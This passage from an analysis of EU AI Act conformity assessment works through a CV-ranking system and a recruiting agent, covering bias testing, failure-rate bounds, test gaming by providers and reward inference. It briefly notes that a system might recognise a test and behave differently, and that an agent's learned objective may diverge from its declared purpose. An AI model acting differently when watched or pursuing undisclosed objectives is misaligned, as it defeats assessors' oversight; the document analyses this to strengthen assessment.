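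The standard also does not let providers of biometric systems use the internal-control route. That option depends on standards for the requirements in Section 2, whereas this standard covers Article 17, which is in Section 3. Until the Commission publishes references to standards for the Section 2 requirements, or adopts common specifications for them, these providers will need a notified body.

Drafts on other subjects went out for comment in May 2026. Of these, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) is the most likely to affect how providers test under Article 9. CEN-CENELEC planned to publish *prEN 18282*, on cybersecurity, in January 2027 and *prEN 18229-1*, on logging, in May 2027. Outsiders have found this work hard to follow. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness.

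### A system that ranks CVs

Suppose a company trains a system on recruiters' past choices for payroll jobs. When one of two similar applicants had taken a two-year career break, the recruiters chose the other 75% of the time. With β = 1, the fitted score for a break is −ln 3, or about −1.10.

The recruiters may have thought that someone returning from a break would lack the knowledge of current tax rules that the job requires. Or they may have doubted the commitment of people who take breaks, a prejudice that mainly affects mothers. Any mixture of the two could also produce the 75%. Accuracy on held-out decisions can't show which explanation is right.

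To help find out whether the penalty reflects doubts about tax knowledge, the company could give recruiters new pairs of CVs in which both applicants have just passed a test on the tax rules. If recruiters then choose the applicant without a career break in 68% of pairs, the penalty has fallen from 1.10 to 0.75, and doubts about tax knowledge would explain about a third of the original penalty. The rest could be prejudice, or it could reflect another requirement that the test did not cover, such as familiarity with new software. This calculation assumes that recruiters believed the test results and chose as reliably as before.

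Data on how hires performed are less useful than they seem. The company has no such data on the applicants it rejected. Those it hired despite a break may have been exceptional in other ways, and the managers who rated them may share the recruiters' prejudice. A fairer comparison would require the company to hire, or at least assess thoroughly, some applicants chosen at random.

EU equality law settles part of the question that behaviour leaves open, by supplying a normative assumption from outside the recruiters' choices. It forbids them to prefer men as such, with narrow exceptions, even if they would endorse that preference after long reflection. A neutral criterion that mainly disadvantages women, such as a penalty for career breaks, is lawful only if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Without having to decide whether the recruiters made a mistake about their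 own preferences, an assessor must still judge whether the payroll job needs recent experience enough to justify the penalty, and whether a short tax course would do instead.

The declared purpose determines which evidence counts towards accuracy. If the provider says the system "predicts which applicants your recruiters would shortlist", accuracy on past decisions is a suitable metric. If it says the system "identifies the most suitable applicants", it has to explain why agreement with recruiters measures suitability. A provider can therefore make its accuracy claim easier to support by declaring a narrower purpose. But Article 10 requires it to examine its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, whatever purpose it declares.

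To look for such biases, the provider may need to know applicants' ethnic origin or health. Article 4a allows it to use this information only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. The provider must strictly protect the information and delete it after correcting the bias.

An assessor of this system might want to establish any of the following claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Does the Act require it? |
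|---|---|---|---|
| The system predicts recruiters' choices | Accuracy on held-out decisions | New applicants and vacancies resemble past ones | Yes, if this is the declared purpose |
| It finds suitable applicants | Thorough assessment of a random sample of applicants | The assessment measures suitability | Yes, if this is the declared purpose |
| It does not discriminate unlawfully | Error rates by group; pairs of CVs that differ in one detail | The groups and details cover the ways in which bias could arise | Providers must examine data for bias and report on discriminatory impacts |
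| A specified failure is rare | Random tests with no failures | The tests represent real use | Tests against thresholds, but with no fixed number |
| The provider trained it for the stated aim | Training code, data and labels | The records are complete | Yes, in the documentation |
| The recruiters' choices expressed job requirements | Experiments such as the tax test | A judgement about what the job may require | Not as such, though providers must state their assumptions |
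| The system pursues the stated aim in new conditions | Tests in changed conditions, internal activity, inferred rewards | The system's planner and the relevant features are known | Not as such; robustness and foreseeable risks cover part of it |

### What 3,000 tests without a failure support

The figures in a test report can look most impressive when failures are rare. Suppose the assessor changes only the first name on a CV and counts a failure if the applicant moves more than ten places in the ranking. She tests 3,000 CVs drawn at random from real applications and finds no failures. A system with failure rate p passes all 3,000 tests with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This equals 5% when p is 0.0998%, so she can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

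If employers use the system to rank 500,000 applicants a year, a failure rate just under 0.1% would still mean almost 500 failures a year. The result doesn't cover other kinds of failure, such as a penalty for career breaks. It is also much weaker for a subgroup of applicants or when the tests are not independent.

| Result | Upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| No failures in 3,000 independent tests | 0.10% |
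| One failure in 3,000 | 0.16% |
| No failures among the 150 applicants with a foreign degree | 2.0% |
| No failures in 3,000 CVs from only 30 vacancies, if a fault affects a whole vacancy at once | 9.5% of vacancies |

In the last case, the other 99 CVs from each vacancy add almost no evidence, because all 100 would pass or fail together. The assessor would have done better to test one CV from each of 3,000 vacancies.

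Retesting can also produce a pass by luck. A version with a failure rate of exactly 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing. If the provider makes 20 such versions, tests each on 3,000 fresh CVs and submits the first to pass, it has a 64% chance of finding one. Reusing the same CVs is worse, because developers can fix those particular cases without fixing the fault elsewhere. An assessor therefore has good reason to ask for the complete test logs and the dated, signed test reports that Annex IV requires.

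The limit holds only for the conditions from which she drew the CVs. It may no longer apply if an employer uses the system in another country or applicants start writing their CVs with a chatbot. A system that can recognise a test might also behave differently during it, though a simple ranker has less opportunity to do so than an agent.

Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use, which addresses changes in conditions. A provider could test 750 fresh CVs every quarter and, if none failed, put an upper bound of 0.4% on that quarter's failure rate. Complaints are a poor substitute for testing, because an applicant the system ranked 200th rarely learns why nobody called.

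A system that keeps learning raises a further difficulty. Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. If recruiters mostly read the first 20 CVs and the system is retrained on their shortlists, its early rankings can reinforce themselves. Article 15 requires providers to reduce the risk of such feedback loops. The original 3,000 tests would not show whether the provider had succeeded, because they tested an earlier version.

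### Inferred rewards as a source of leads

Reward inference adds little to the assessment of a CV ranker, because the ranker already gives every applicant a score. An assessor who can submit CVs can see how the score changes when she adds a career break or removes a degree. Determining the recruiters' objective is the hard part, and fitting another reward to the ranker's output would not reveal it.

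Inferring a reward from behaviour could add more to the assessment of a recruiting agent that searches for candidates, writes to some of them and decides when to stop. Suppose the provider states that the agent optimises the quality of the shortlist. Records of the agent's actions show that in 90% of choices between two equally qualified candidates, it writes first to the one likely to reply sooner. The fitted reward for a quick reply is ln 9, or about 2.2, and the documentation does not mention reply times. The assessor can test this directly by giving the agent pairs of candidates who differ only in how quickly they tend to reply. If the test confirms the pattern, her finding no longer depends on the inferred reward.

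Annex VII is compatible with this use, because it lets a notified body demand further evidence and tests. An inferred reward might also help the body obtain the model's parameters. If two rewards fit all the agent's recorded actions but predict different treatment of part-time workers, for example, the body has a specific reason to think the records are not enough. It would have to test the disputed cases before requesting the parameters, because access depends on having tried other reasonable means.

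After sale, a provider could fit the same reward model every quarter and check whether the weight on quick replies had changed. A rise from 2.2 to 3 would be a reason to investigate, even if the fitted value isn't the agent's true reward. The cause might be harmless, such as a new group of candidates whose reply times were a better guide to their interest in the job.

Certifying a system because its inferred reward matches its declared purpose would be much harder to defend, since the match would depend on the assumed planner and features. Every test relies on assumptions, including the assumption that 3,000 CVs represent real use. But an assessor can make that assumption true by drawing the CVs at random, and she can then calculate the remaining uncertainty. She has no similar procedure for ensuring that she has included every feature the agent's reward depends on.

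A certificate also probably does not need to cover the agent's learned objective. An agent that meets suitable thresholds throughout its intended use can satisfy the accuracy requirement even if its objective differs slightly from the intended one. The strongest reason to assess the objective is that it would help predict the agent's behaviour outside ordinary use, which an assessor has to consider because Article 9 covers reasonably foreseeable misuse and Article 15 covers robustness. But a reward inferred from ordinary use is least reliable in those conditions, and if the assessor can foresee a condition, she will usually learn more by testing the agent in it.

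Internal control makes the problem worse, because the provider would choose the features, the baseline and the method, and then judge the result. If several rewards fitted about equally well, as Joselowitz and colleagues found, the provider could report the most reassuring one. Fixing the method in advance and reporting every run would prevent this, but would not reveal a feature the provider had left out.

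If an inferred reward raises a concern, an assessor can reasonably investigate or withhold a certificate until the provider explains the finding. A reassuring inferred reward should carry little weight in a decision to grant the certificate.

Article 43 and Annexes IV and VII neither name reward inference as a method nor exclude it. EN 18286 covers quality management, and the drafts of May 2026 cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging. Guidance on testing a system's objectives would fit most naturally in the risk management standard. These documents do not publicly associate any standard or notified body with the technique, but an assessor could already use it under the existing rules.
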